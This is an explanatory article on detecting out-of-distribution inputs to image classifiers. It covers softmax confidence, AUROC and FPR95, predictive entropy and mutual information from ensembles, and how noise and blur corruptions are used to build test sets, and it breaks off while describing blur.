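# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs with predictive entropy and mutual information, tested on synthetically corrupted data

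## What is out-of-distribution detection, and why test it with corrupted inputs?

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs that differ from the data a machine-learning model was trained on. Most work on it concerns classifiers, which sort inputs into a fixed list of categories. Developers usually train and test a classifier on examples from one source, and so assume that inputs in use will come from the same distribution as the training data. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) call this the closed-world assumption in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*. It does not always hold in practice. In their example, a food classifier on a website will eventually receive a selfie, which it should ideally reject or hand to a person instead of naming a dish.

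A popular way to catch such inputs is to measure the classifier's uncertainty about its answer and flag the input when that uncertainty is high. Researchers often test this method on synthetically corrupted data, meaning ordinary test images that they have blurred or added noise to.

A classifier that assigns small satellite images to land-cover classes such as forest, pasture and river might receive four images. The first is a clean image of a forest, from the same satellite as the training images. The second is a blurred copy of the first. The third shows a similar forest, but another satellite's sensor captured it with different colours and resolution. The fourth is a photograph of a cat.

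Every example except the cat is close to real research. In *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection*, Anumasa, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained networks on EuroSAT, a public collection of satellite images with land-cover labels. Groups of five networks classified about 98.5% of clean test images correctly. But region, season, lighting, atmosphere and sensor can change between training and use, and high accuracy on clean images doesn't guarantee high accuracy after those changes.

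### From an image to class probabilities

For each image the network computes one raw number per class, a logit, and a higher logit favours that class. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of the $K$ classes into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}$$

Suppose the clean forest image produces logits of 4 for forest, 1 for pasture and 0 for river. Their exponentials are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1, which add up to 58.3. Dividing each exponential by that sum gives probabilities of about 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017.

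The probabilities always add up to one, and the list has no entry for "none of these", so the network has to divide the whole probability among forest, pasture and river even for the cat photograph. Because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, one class can still get a high probability when the cat matches all three badly. Logits of −10, −13 and −14, which suggest three poor matches, give exactly the same probabilities as 4, 1 and 0, with 0.936 for forest.

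Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network that recognises handwritten digits, and on average the network gave its chosen digit a probability of 91%. They attribute this to the exponential function in softmax, which turns small differences between logits into large differences in probability. For example, a class whose logit is 3 higher than another's is about twenty times as probable. A high softmax probability means only that one known class scored higher than the others, which can happen by accident with real objects too. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that a network that separates cats from dogs may confidently mislabel an airplane if it happens to have some feature that distinguishes cats from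 dogs.

### Which differences count

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. Taken literally, this definition makes almost everything OOD. For example, next year's satellite images will differ a little from this year's. Anyone designing a test therefore has to choose which differences to count.

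Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) noted in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a broad benchmark of detection methods, that earlier work lacked a formal definition of OOD, and they proposed one. Their definition compares joint distributions of inputs and labels. A distribution is OOD if there are regions that contain as close to 100% of its probability, and as close to 0% of the ID distribution's, as one likes, which means the two hardly overlap. Pictures of cars are OOD for an animal classifier because the animal data contains no pictures labelled "car".

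Most papers use a rougher division into two kinds of change. Covariate shift changes how inputs look but leaves their correct labels unchanged. Semantic shift introduces inputs that belong to none of the training classes. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as two independent axes and gives a driving example of each. Night-time changes the appearance of familiar categories, while a bicycle is a new category if the system has never learned it. An input can show both shifts at once, as the cat photograph does. Semantic shift alone would require a fifth image in the satellite example, such as a glacier photographed by the usual satellite when the list has no glacier class.

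| Input to the land-cover classifier | Covariate shift | Semantic shift |
|---|---|---|
| Clean forest image | no | no |
| Blurred forest image | yes | no |
| Forest through another sensor | yes | no |
| Glacier, usual satellite | little | yes |
| Photograph of a cat | yes | yes |

Researchers also divide OOD inputs into near and far. *COOkeD* (2025) defines near-OOD data as differing from the training data only by semantic shift, and far-OOD data as also having a large covariate shift. By this definition, the glacier is near-OOD and the cat is far-OOD. For a system that looks for COVID-19 in chest X-rays, *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and Liu, 2022) uses bone X-rays and CT scans as near-OOD data, and handwritten digits and everyday objects as far-OOD data.

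Studies draw the boundary between near and far OOD differently. Anumasa and colleagues took both sets from one worldwide collection of satellite images. Their near set has classes that overlap in meaning with EuroSAT's, and their far set has classes with no direct counterpart, which could well include glaciers. Zhang and colleagues grouped the OOD data for their small-image tests by content, but for ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 varied classes, they grouped it by how hard it was for existing detectors to identify. The ImageNet grouping makes far-OOD inputs easier to detect by construction, so better scores on them are expected.

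Some researchers count the blurred forest and the forest from another sensor as OOD, while others insist that a good classifier should still recognise the forest.

### A score, a threshold and two ways of grading them

A detector needs a scoring function and a threshold. The scoring function gives each input a number, which by the convention here is higher for less familiar inputs. The detector flags inputs whose scores reach the threshold and accepts the rest. The simplest score is one minus the largest softmax probability, so it rises as the classifier becomes less sure. The clean forest image above scores 1 − 0.936, or about 0.06.

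A lower threshold catches more OOD inputs but also raises more false alarms. The right balance depends on the use, so researchers usually evaluate the score with a measure that doesn't depend on any one threshold. The standard one is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of OOD inputs that the detector catches against the share of ID inputs that it flags by mistake, for every possible threshold. The area under it is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input.

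This makes it easy to compute by hand for a small set. For example, three clean satellite images might score 0.06, 0.10 and 0.40, the last because it shows forest and pasture side by side. Three unrelated photographs might score 0.20, 0.30 and 0.60. Each of the nine possible pairs of a photograph and a satellite image counts as one point if the photograph scores higher.

| | ID 0.06 | ID 0.10 | ID 0.40 |
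|---|---|---|---|
| **OOD 0.20** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **OOD 0.30** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **OOD 0.60** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Seven points out of nine give an AUROC of 0.78. A tie would count as half a point. A score that carries no information has an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect score has an AUROC of 1. Many papers report AUROC as a percentage.

The AUROC does not depend on how rare OOD inputs are. Suppose 10 images out of 10,000 are OOD, and the detector flags 95% of them and 5% of the rest. It will correctly flag nine or ten images and raise about 500 false alarms. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned about such imbalances and reported a second measure that depends on the proportion of OOD inputs.

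FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, measures performance at one strict threshold. Its meaning depends on which inputs a paper treats as positive. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, treat ID inputs as positive. They set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, and FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs it wrongly accepts. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, treat OOD inputs as positive. Their detector flags 95% of OOD inputs at the threshold, and FPR95 is the share of ID inputs it wrongly flags.

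These numbers can be very different. Six images are too few to reach exactly 95%, so this example uses 100%. To accept all three satellite images above, the threshold must be higher than 0.40, which also accepts two of the three photographs, an error rate of 67%. To catch all three photographs, the threshold must drop to 0.20, which wrongly flags one satellite image, an error rate of 33%. The AUROC is 0.78 either way, because swapping the classes and reversing the scores leaves every comparison unchanged.

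Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, found that papers cite one another's results while switching between the two definitions of the positive class without explanation. Definitions can differ even between papers with authors in common. The 2022 full-spectrum paper treats ID as positive, while *OpenOOD v1.5*, which shares two of its authors, treats OOD as positive. The confusion continues in recent work, with *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) again treating ID as positive.

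The satellite study shows why the definition of FPR95 matters. Anumasa and colleagues averaged the probabilities of five networks and tested them on UCM, a set of aerial photographs from another source. Using the largest averaged probability as the score, they report an AUROC of 94.8% and an FPR95 of 23.7%. By their definition, nearly a quarter of the foreign images are mistaken for familiar ones. Under the other definition, the same figure would mean that nearly a quarter of ordinary satellite images trigger false alarms.

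Detectors can also rank differently on the two measures. In another comparison on UCM, the same researchers went from one network with five output layers to three such networks. The AUROC rose from 94.7% to 96.0%, but the FPR95 got worse, from 21.9% to 25.8%. The figures vary enough between combinations of networks that the worsening may be partly due to chance. Still, a detector can get better at ranking inputs overall without getting better at the threshold someone will use.

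### From one network's confidence to several networks' predictions

The term "out-of-distribution detection" goes back to the Hendrycks and Gimpel paper, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). The paper appeared online in October 2016 and at a conference in 2017, the year that most accounts give for the start of the field. Its method, now usually called the baseline, uses the largest softmax probability. Hendrycks and Gimpel showed that this probability is a poor measure of confidence, but found that it still tends to be higher for in-distribution inputs than for others. For example, although the noise images received 91% on average, real digits mostly received more, and the AUROC was 90%. For a network trained on ten classes of everyday objects and animals, the AUROC was 95% against photographs of scenes and 97% against noise.

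The paper already included a test on corrupted inputs, in speech recognition. Hendrycks and Gimpel added noise from airports, streets, restaurants and trains to recordings, quietly enough that a listener could still hear the speaker clearly. The baseline distinguished noisy from clean speech with an AUROC of at least 98% for every type of noise, compared with 85% for recordings in Chinese. Results were much weaker with a second network, with an AUROC of only 68% for restaurant noise. The noise had barely raised that network's error rate, from 29.7% to 30.4%, and Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that its softmax probabilities therefore held little useful information. How well a confidence score detects a corruption may thus depend on how much the corruption raises the particular network's error rate.

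Li and colleagues still counted the baseline among the most competitive methods in 2025. Its weakness is that a single network gives only one set of probabilities for each image, which doesn't show whether an equally good network would have given different ones. Two techniques produce several sets of probabilities for each image. A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately from different random starts. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times, switching off a random selection of its units on each pass.

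Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared these and other techniques on shifted data. They used ensembles of ten networks and found that five would give most of the benefit. Several sets of probabilities for the same input can be used to compute new scores, such as predictive entropy, which measures the total uncertainty in the averaged prediction, and mutual information, which measures how much the separate predictions disagree.

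### The appeal of corrupted inputs

Testing any of these scores requires unfamiliar inputs. Researchers can take these from another dataset, but then they must check that it contains none of the training classes. For one test, Zhang and colleagues had to remove 1,203 overlapping images from one OOD collection and 1,305 from another. Corrupting the existing test images avoids this work and takes only a short program.

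The standard collection is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 kinds of corruption at five severities to the 50,000 labelled ImageNet validation images, producing 3.75 million corrupted images. Many of the corruptions imitate problems with real cameras, such as noise in poor light, blur from a moving camera, and frost on the lens. Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to know whether classifiers still give the right answer under such conditions, and other researchers later used the images to study uncertainty.

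Corrupted inputs are useful for testing in large part because experimenters can control their severity. They can increase blur step by step and measure how the score changes, whereas an object such as a cat is either in the picture or not. Anumasa and colleagues tested increasing blur with five networks on EuroSAT satellite images. The average predictive entropy was 0.076 for clean images and 0.557, 0.707 and 0.752 for small, medium and large blur. Rotating the images by 90 degrees raised it only to 0.104, presumably because a view from above has no right way up.

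Corrupted images also keep their labels. The blurred forest is still a forest, so one can measure accuracy and uncertainty on the same images and see whether uncertainty rises as accuracy falls. This is impossible with the cat, because none of the classifier's classes is correct. Ovadia and colleagues could compare predictions on corrupted images with the true labels at every severity, but for wholly OOD data they had to rely on measures that use only the predictions.

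Strong corruption can weaken this advantage. *SwordBench* (2026), an image benchmark that reuses ImageNet-C, leaves out the highest severity because the damage often hides the object. A person might not be able to identify the object in such an image, even though the file keeps its original label.

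## What do predictive entropy and mutual information measure, and how are they computed?

When several networks classify the same satellite image, their combined prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Each network may spread its probability over several classes, or each may assign high probability to a different class. Predictive entropy (PE) rises in both cases, while mutual information (MI) rises only when their predictions differ. Each network, or each random pass through a single network, is called a member.

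### Two scores from one set of predictions

Both scores use entropy, the standard measure of how widely a distribution spreads its probability. For probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ over $K$ classes it is

$$H(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \ln p_k$$

where a class with probability 0 contributes nothing. Entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability. It reaches its maximum, $\ln K$, when all classes are equally likely, which is about 0.693 for two classes and 2.303 for ten. The natural logarithm gives entropy in nats. Some papers use base 2 and report bits, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

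Suppose there are $M$ members, and member $m$ gives the probabilities $p_m$. Their average is

$$\bar p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m$$

Three quantities follow from it:

$$\text{PE} = H(\bar p), \qquad \text{expected entropy} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m), \qquad \text{MI} = \text{PE} - \text{expected entropy}$$

Predictive entropy is the entropy of the members' average prediction. Expected entropy is the average entropy of their individual predictions, so it does not depend on whether the members favour the same class.

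Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, compared these quantities as ways to detect images altered to fool a classifier. They treat MI as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's lack of knowledge and could be reduced with more data. Researchers commonly interpret expected entropy as aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity or noise in the data and which more data would not reduce. Smith and Gal's example of aleatoric uncertainty is a fair coin, for which the best forecast is still 50–50 after a million tosses. PE combines the two and measures total uncertainty about the label.

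This reading of expected entropy is only approximate. If every member's prediction is uncertain because all the members have failed to learn the same thing, expected entropy includes that uncertainty, as Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) point out in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*.

### A worked example with two members

In this example, two networks classify inputs as forest or pasture. Each pair of numbers below gives the probabilities of forest and pasture, in that order, and the scores are in nats.

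| Member A | Member B | PE | Expected entropy | MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.99) | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.611 | 0.509 | 0.102 |

If both members give forest a probability of 0.99, their predictions are confident and agree, so both scores are low. Low scores are expected for a clean forest image, but both networks could also give forest a probability of 0.99 for a photograph of a cat. Neither score could then flag the cat, because both depend only on the members' probabilities.

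If both members give 0.5 to each class, PE is at its maximum for two classes, but MI is 0 because the members' predictions are identical. This might happen with an image that shows trees on one side and grass on the other, where either label would fit.

When one member strongly predicts forest and the other strongly predicts pasture, the average is again (0.5, 0.5) and PE is again 0.693. But each member's own entropy is only 0.056, so nearly all of the total comes from disagreement. Using MI to detect unfamiliar inputs relies on those inputs producing this pattern. The networks learn from the training data to treat ordinary forests alike, but they may differ on images unlike any they were trained on.

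PE alone therefore cannot distinguish an ambiguous image from one on which confident members disagree. Smith and Gal give the example of a handwritten digit that could be a 1 or a 7. It would have high PE and low MI, so a detector based on PE would raise a false alarm. Most real inputs are more like the last row, where the members differ somewhat and at least one is also unsure.

### Why the difference measures disagreement

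Subtracting one entropy from another doesn't obviously give a measure of disagreement. To see why it does, write out both entropies:

$$\text{MI} = -\sum_k \bar p_k \ln \bar p_k + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_k p_{m,k} \ln p_{m,k}$$

The $\bar p_k$ in front of the first logarithm is itself an average over members, so the first sum can go inside the average:

$$\text{MI} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sum_k p_{m,k} \ln \frac{p_{m,k}}{\bar p_k} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \text{KL}(p_m \,\|\, \bar p)$$

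The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero if the two are identical and positive otherwise. MI is therefore the average KL divergence of the members' predictions from their mean. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024) also sets out this equivalence. For the two contradictory networks, each divergence is 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.5) = 0.637, so their average is 0.637, as before.

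MI cannot be negative, because it is a KL divergence. It also cannot exceed PE, because it equals PE minus the expected entropy, which is never negative. Smith and Gal conclude from this upper bound that when an attacker alters an image until the classifier is confident of a wrong answer, PE falls, and a low enough PE forces MI to be low as well.

MI also cannot exceed $\ln M$, where $M$ is the number of members. Each member supplies one $M$-th of the average, so its probability for a class is at most $M$ times the average probability, and the logarithm of the ratio of the two is at most $\ln M$. This limit is 1.609 for five members, 0.693 for two, and 0 for one. An ordinary network that always gives the same output for the same input therefore has an MI of 0 for every input. Its PE is still usable and equals the entropy of its softmax probabilities.

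Even well below the ceiling, a small group tends to understate disagreement, because each member's prediction is compared with a mean that includes it. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues correct for this by multiplying by $M/(M-1)$, which doubles the score for two members and raises it by a quarter for five. The correction assumes that the predictions are close together. For the two contradictory networks, it would give 1.27, which is more than the largest possible entropy for two classes. Multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change their order, so the AUROC stays the same. The correction matters when someone compares MI values between groups of different sizes, or reuses a threshold from one group on another of a different size.

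Some researchers use a simpler measure of disagreement, the variance of the members' probabilities. Smith and Gal showed that this variance is proportional to the first term in a series expansion of MI, which could explain why it worked fairly well in earlier studies. For the contradictory networks, the first term is 0.480, compared with an exact MI of 0.637.

### What a label would reveal about the model

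MI came into machine learning as a way to decide which data to label. In active learning, a program has many unlabelled examples and must choose which ones a person should label next. Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, started from the aim of learning as much as possible about the model's parameters $\theta$. Given training data $D$, they wanted the input $x$ whose label $y$ would reduce the entropy of the parameters the most on average:

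$$H[\theta \mid D] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\, H[\theta \mid y, x, D]$$

This is hard to compute because the model has many parameters and must be updated separately for each combination of a candidate input and a possible label. For 1,000 candidates and ten classes, that means 10,000 updates. Houlsby and colleagues also wanted to use Gaussian processes, models with infinitely many parameters, for which the expression is poorly defined.

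They solved the problem by noticing that the expression is the mutual information between the label and the parameters. Mutual information is symmetric: the label reveals as much about the parameters, on average, as the parameters would reveal about the label. The same quantity is therefore

$$H[y \mid x, D] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\, H[y \mid x, \theta]$$

Mutual information is predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the predictions made under each set of plausible parameters, with the average taken over all such parameters instead of a few ensemble members. It can be computed from label entropies alone, without updating the model for each candidate input.

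Both routes give the same number for the two contradictory networks. Suppose one of the two is right, and each is equally likely to be. The entropy over which one is right is ln 2, or 0.693. If a person then labels the image "forest", Bayes' rule gives the network that favoured forest a probability of 0.99 and the other 0.01, and the entropy drops to 0.056. The label "pasture" would swap these probabilities and reduce the entropy by the same amount. The expected drop is therefore 0.637, which is the MI in the table. If both networks had predicted (0.5, 0.5), either label would have left them equally likely to be right, and the drop would have been 0.

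Houlsby and colleagues called their method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD, because it selects inputs for which plausible parameter settings each give confident predictions, but the predictions disagree. Methods based only on total entropy could keep selecting inputs near the boundary between two classes or in noisy regions, where the model learns little from the labels. Many papers still call MI the BALD score. Schweighofer and colleagues credit Houlsby's group with introducing this way of measuring uncertainty, and list Yarin Gal's 2016 work and Smith and Gal's paper among those that popularised it.

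Interpreting mutual information as information gained requires the members to be samples from the posterior, the probability distribution over the weights given the training data. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) notes that in practice people use the formula without meeting this condition, for example with Monte Carlo dropout. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) argues that disagreement between separately trained networks reflects how they were optimised, not what they have yet to learn.

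### Where the members come from

No one can compute the posterior of a neural network exactly, so each method of obtaining members approximates it, and the methods differ greatly in how much computation they need.

The simplest way to get approximate posterior samples is to train a deep ensemble. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, gives the usual argument that separately trained networks can serve as such samples because their random starting weights and the noise in training lead them to different solutions that all fit the data. But training compute and memory grow in proportion to the number of networks. According to Turkoglu, Mühlematter and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles*, even four members are often impractical for models with billions of parameters.

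Monte Carlo dropout needs only one trained network. Developers already used dropout during training to prevent overfitting. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) interpreted this training as approximate Bayesian inference. Under this interpretation, each run of the trained network with dropout left on uses one member drawn from an approximate posterior. This works with any network trained with dropout, but a hundred members require a hundred passes per image. Turkoglu and colleagues write that the method often underestimates uncertainty and gives overconfident predictions on OOD inputs.

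Variational inference learns a distribution over the weights. In its common form, each weight has a mean and a spread instead of a single value, and each member is a random draw of the weights. This doubles the number of parameters and treats the weights as independent. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, use fewer parameters by writing each large weight matrix as the product of two thin ones. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a million entries, while two thin matrices of width 15 have 30,000 in total. Their networks use up to 33 times fewer parameters than an ensemble of five, although the ensembles can assign more probability to the correct labels on in-distribution data.

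The Laplace approximation starts with a network trained in the ordinary way and fits a Gaussian distribution around its final weights. The distribution is narrower in directions where changing the weights has more effect on the fit to the training data. Schweighofer and colleagues, like many others, apply the approximation only to the last layer, so all the members share the earlier layers and sampling another member takes little compute.

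Hamiltonian Monte Carlo comes closest to true posterior sampling. It treats the weights as the position of a particle and simulates the particle's motion, so that over a long run it visits each region roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. Each step requires new gradients, and Toure and Stephens consider this kind of iterative sampling prohibitive for large models. More faithful sampling also does not by itself make a network reliable on noisy images.

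Attaching several output layers, or heads, to one shared network, the backbone, is the least resource-intensive option. In the satellite study by Anumasa and colleagues, the backbone had about 12.5 million parameters and each head about 0.1 million, so five heads added about 4% to the backbone's parameter count.

| Source of members | What differs between members | Cost of preparing them | Cost per image for $M$ members |
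|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | all the weights | $M$ training runs | $M$ full passes |
| Monte Carlo dropout | which units are off | one training run | $M$ full passes |
| Variational inference | weights drawn from a learned distribution | one run, about twice the parameters | $M$ full passes |
| Last-layer Laplace | weights of the last layer | one run, then fitting the distribution | one full pass, $M$ last layers |
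| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | all the weights | a very long sampling run | $M$ full passes |
| Several heads | the heads | one run, then training the heads | one full pass, $M$ heads |

Other methods fall between a full ensemble and separate heads. Turkoglu and colleagues split each weight matrix of a large pretrained model into a set of directions and a number for each direction that sets its strength. The ensemble members share the directions, but each learns its own numbers. For a language model with 7 billion parameters, 16 members add only about 0.2% to the parameter count.

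Anumasa and colleagues used MI to compare three of these sources on the UCM aerial photographs. With one type of network, the AUROC was 85.9% for Monte Carlo dropout, 93.0% for a last-layer Laplace approximation and 95.2% for a deep ensemble of five. With another type, the order was the same but the scores were closer, at 88.2%, 89.4% and 91.8%. MI therefore depends on the source of the members as well as on the image and the architecture, so a result from one source may not hold for another.

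### The computation in code

Once the members exist, the rest takes a few lines, whichever method produced them:

```
for each member m = 1 ... M:
    p[m] = softmax(logits of member m for image x)
    h[m] = -sum over classes k of p[m][k] * ln(p[m][k])

mean = (p[1] + ... + p[M]) / M

PE               = -sum over classes k of mean[k] * ln(mean[k])
expected_entropy = (h[1] + ... + h[M]) / M
MI               = PE - expected_entropy
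```

The code averages probabilities, not logits. Averaging the logits first gives a different combined prediction, so the difference between the entropies no longer equals the average KL divergence. Monte Carlo dropout also requires dropout to stay on when running the network. Most software turns it off after training, which makes every pass identical and every MI zero.

### Members that are too alike

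MI measures only disagreement among the chosen members. If the members are nearly identical, MI stays low on every input, even very unfamiliar ones.

Heads on a shared backbone are especially prone to this. Anumasa and colleagues froze the backbone and trained five heads on it. The heads learn from the same features and labels and minimise the same error, so they can settle on nearly the same predictions even though their weights differ. The researchers call this diversity collapse.

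They addressed this by rewarding disagreement during training. To find images on which networks naturally disagree, they used the blur test on EuroSAT described earlier. Average MI was 0.023 on clean images, 0.263 under medium blur and 0.288 under large blur. Expected entropy, which is PE minus MI, also rose, from 0.053 on clean images to 0.444 under medium blur and 0.464 under large blur, so blur made the individual networks less certain as well as less consistent with one another.

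They then trained the heads on a mixture, blurring each image with a probability of 0.3. On clean images, every head had to predict the correct label. On blurred ones the labels played no part, and the training objective rewarded the heads for differing:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error on clean images} - 0.3 \times \text{average MI on blurred images}$$

With three backbones of five heads each, this raised the AUROC of MI on UCM from 93.3% to 96.0% for one type of network and from 91.3% to 92.7% for the other. Accuracy on clean images changed by at most 0.1 percentage points. The three backbones and their heads contain about as many parameters as 3.1 ordinary networks. Their AUROC was slightly higher than that of five full networks, but the full ensemble had a better FPR95 for the first type of network.

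Blurred images would be a poor test of these heads. Training directly made their MI high on blur, so a good result would be little evidence of how they handle other unfamiliar inputs. The UCM photographs are a fairer test because the heads never trained on them.

Sharing part of the training has a similar effect to sharing part of the network. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained small language models together at first, then separately on differently ordered data. The later the models separated, the less they disagreed, and the decline followed a power law. This affects any method that varies a single trained model, including ensembles that save compute by fine-tuning one large pretrained model in several ways.

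Fully separate training doesn't guarantee much disagreement either. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) examined ensembles of networks that process graphs, which are sets of linked points. In classification, MI rarely exceeded 10% of its maximum possible value. The members kept agreeing under covariate shift, even as their errors grew.

### How averaging hides disagreement

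Kirsch's explanation for why disagreement might fade even between separately trained networks starts from an effect of averaging. Suppose that for some image two networks predict (0.99, 0.01) and two others predict (0.01, 0.99). Treated as four members, they have an MI of 0.637. If each network of the first kind is instead paired with one of the second, and each pair's average is treated as a single member, both members predict (0.5, 0.5) and the MI between them is 0. PE is 0.693 either way, because the overall average is the same.

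The disagreement is now within the pairs. In general, the MI of all the networks equals the MI between groups plus the average MI within groups. As the groups grow, each group's average prediction approaches the average over all networks that the training procedure could produce. The groups' predictions therefore become the same, and the MI between them shrinks to zero. Kirsch calls this epistemic uncertainty collapse. Anyone who runs dropout on each of five networks should therefore count every pass as a separate member, because averaging each network's passes first would discard the disagreement among those passes.

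Kirsch showed the effect in a small regression experiment, training networks on four noisy points from a sine curve and comparing ten groups of 1 to 64 networks each. Larger groups disagreed less with each other, even between the training points, where the data provides little information about the curve. Random forests, which average many decision trees, behaved the same way, so the effect is not limited to neural networks.

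Kirsch also regrouped 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of objects and animals, in arrangements ranging from 24 single networks to two groups of twelve. For photographs of house numbers, used as OOD inputs, MI and its AUROC both fell as the groups grew. Kirsch describes the loss of AUROC as modest but large enough to separate the best methods from simple baselines. However, two groups of twelve not only average over more networks but also leave only two predictions to compare, which lowers MI by itself. The sine-curve experiment avoids this problem because it always compares ten groups.

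Kirsch also makes the more ambitious suggestion that a single wide network may in effect already be an ensemble. A wide layer adds up the contributions of many units, which resembles averaging the predictions of many small networks. If this is right, the members of an ensemble should disagree less as they get wider.

Kirsch tested this with groups of ten simple networks trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The widest networks had 128 times as many units in each hidden layer as the narrowest. The OOD inputs were images of clothing from Fashion-MNIST.

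| | Narrowest networks | Widest networks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on digits | 98.0% | 98.5% |
| Mean MI on digits | 0.040 | 0.010 |
| Mean MI on clothing | 0.228 | 0.110 |
| AUROC of MI | 0.824 | 0.848 |
| AUROC of PE | 0.833 | 0.851 |

MI on clothing fell by half while accuracy barely changed, as Kirsch's hypothesis predicts. Yet MI became slightly better at detecting clothing. It had fallen by about three quarters on digits, so the clothing stood out more in relative terms, and AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. The fall in MI is a more serious problem for someone who uses a fixed threshold, since a threshold chosen for narrow networks would flag far fewer images with wide ones. Detection also does not always improve. Kirsch notes that Fellaji and Pennerath, who had earlier reported the same fall in MI, found significantly worse detection with simple networks trained on CIFAR-10.

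Kirsch looked for hidden members inside one wide network by searching for ten subsets of its weights that each still classified the digits well but overlapped as little as possible. Together, the ten subnetworks had nearly as much MI as ten separately trained networks of the full width. Kirsch acknowledges that this fits the hypothesis but does not prove it. The search favoured subsets that differed, so it may have created some of the disagreement. The subnetworks' PE also separated digits from clothing less well than the softmax entropy of the original network.

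Disagreement also falls with size in far larger models. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared language models from several public families, using a measure closely related to MI, and found similar trends for MI itself. Their fitted curves imply that a model with ten times as many parameters shows 24% to 37% less disagreement, depending on the family. The estimated error that the members share, which comparing them cannot reveal, fell faster, by 42% to 53%, so disagreement makes up a growing share of the remaining error. Part of the decline in MI may therefore just reflect that larger models have less left to learn.

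## How are noise and smoothing used to build test sets?

Researchers can make unfamiliar inputs by corrupting real test images or by generating images that don't depict anything, such as one in which every pixel is a random number. Both methods use noise and smoothing, but only the corrupted images have correct labels, which they keep from the originals.

### Adding noise to a real image

Image software commonly represents the brightness of a pixel as a number from 0 for black to 1 for white, and a colour pixel as three such numbers. Additive Gaussian noise changes each number $x$ by a random amount:

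$$x' = \mathrm{clip}(x + \sigma\varepsilon), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a fresh draw from the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. The clip function sets negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so the result is still a valid image.

Shot noise imitates the fact that light arrives as separate photons. If a white pixel receives $c$ photons on average, a pixel of brightness $x$ receives a random number $n$ with mean $cx$:

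$$x' = \mathrm{clip}(n / c), \qquad n \sim \mathrm{Poisson}(cx)$$

Before clipping, the standard deviation of the result is $\sqrt{x/c}$, so the noise depends on the pixel's brightness. With $c = 100$, a fairly bright pixel of 0.64 typically varies by 0.08, and a dark pixel of 0.04 by 0.02, which is half its own value. Lowering $c$, which corresponds to fewer photons, makes the noise stronger.

Impulse noise sets a randomly chosen share of the values to 0 or 1. On a grey image, it looks like scattered salt and pepper. Hendrycks and Dietterich say bit errors can cause it.

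### Smoothing a real image

Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it:

$$x'(i, j) = \sum_{a, b} k(a, b)\, x(i + a, j + b), \qquad \sum_{a,b} k(a, b) = 1$$

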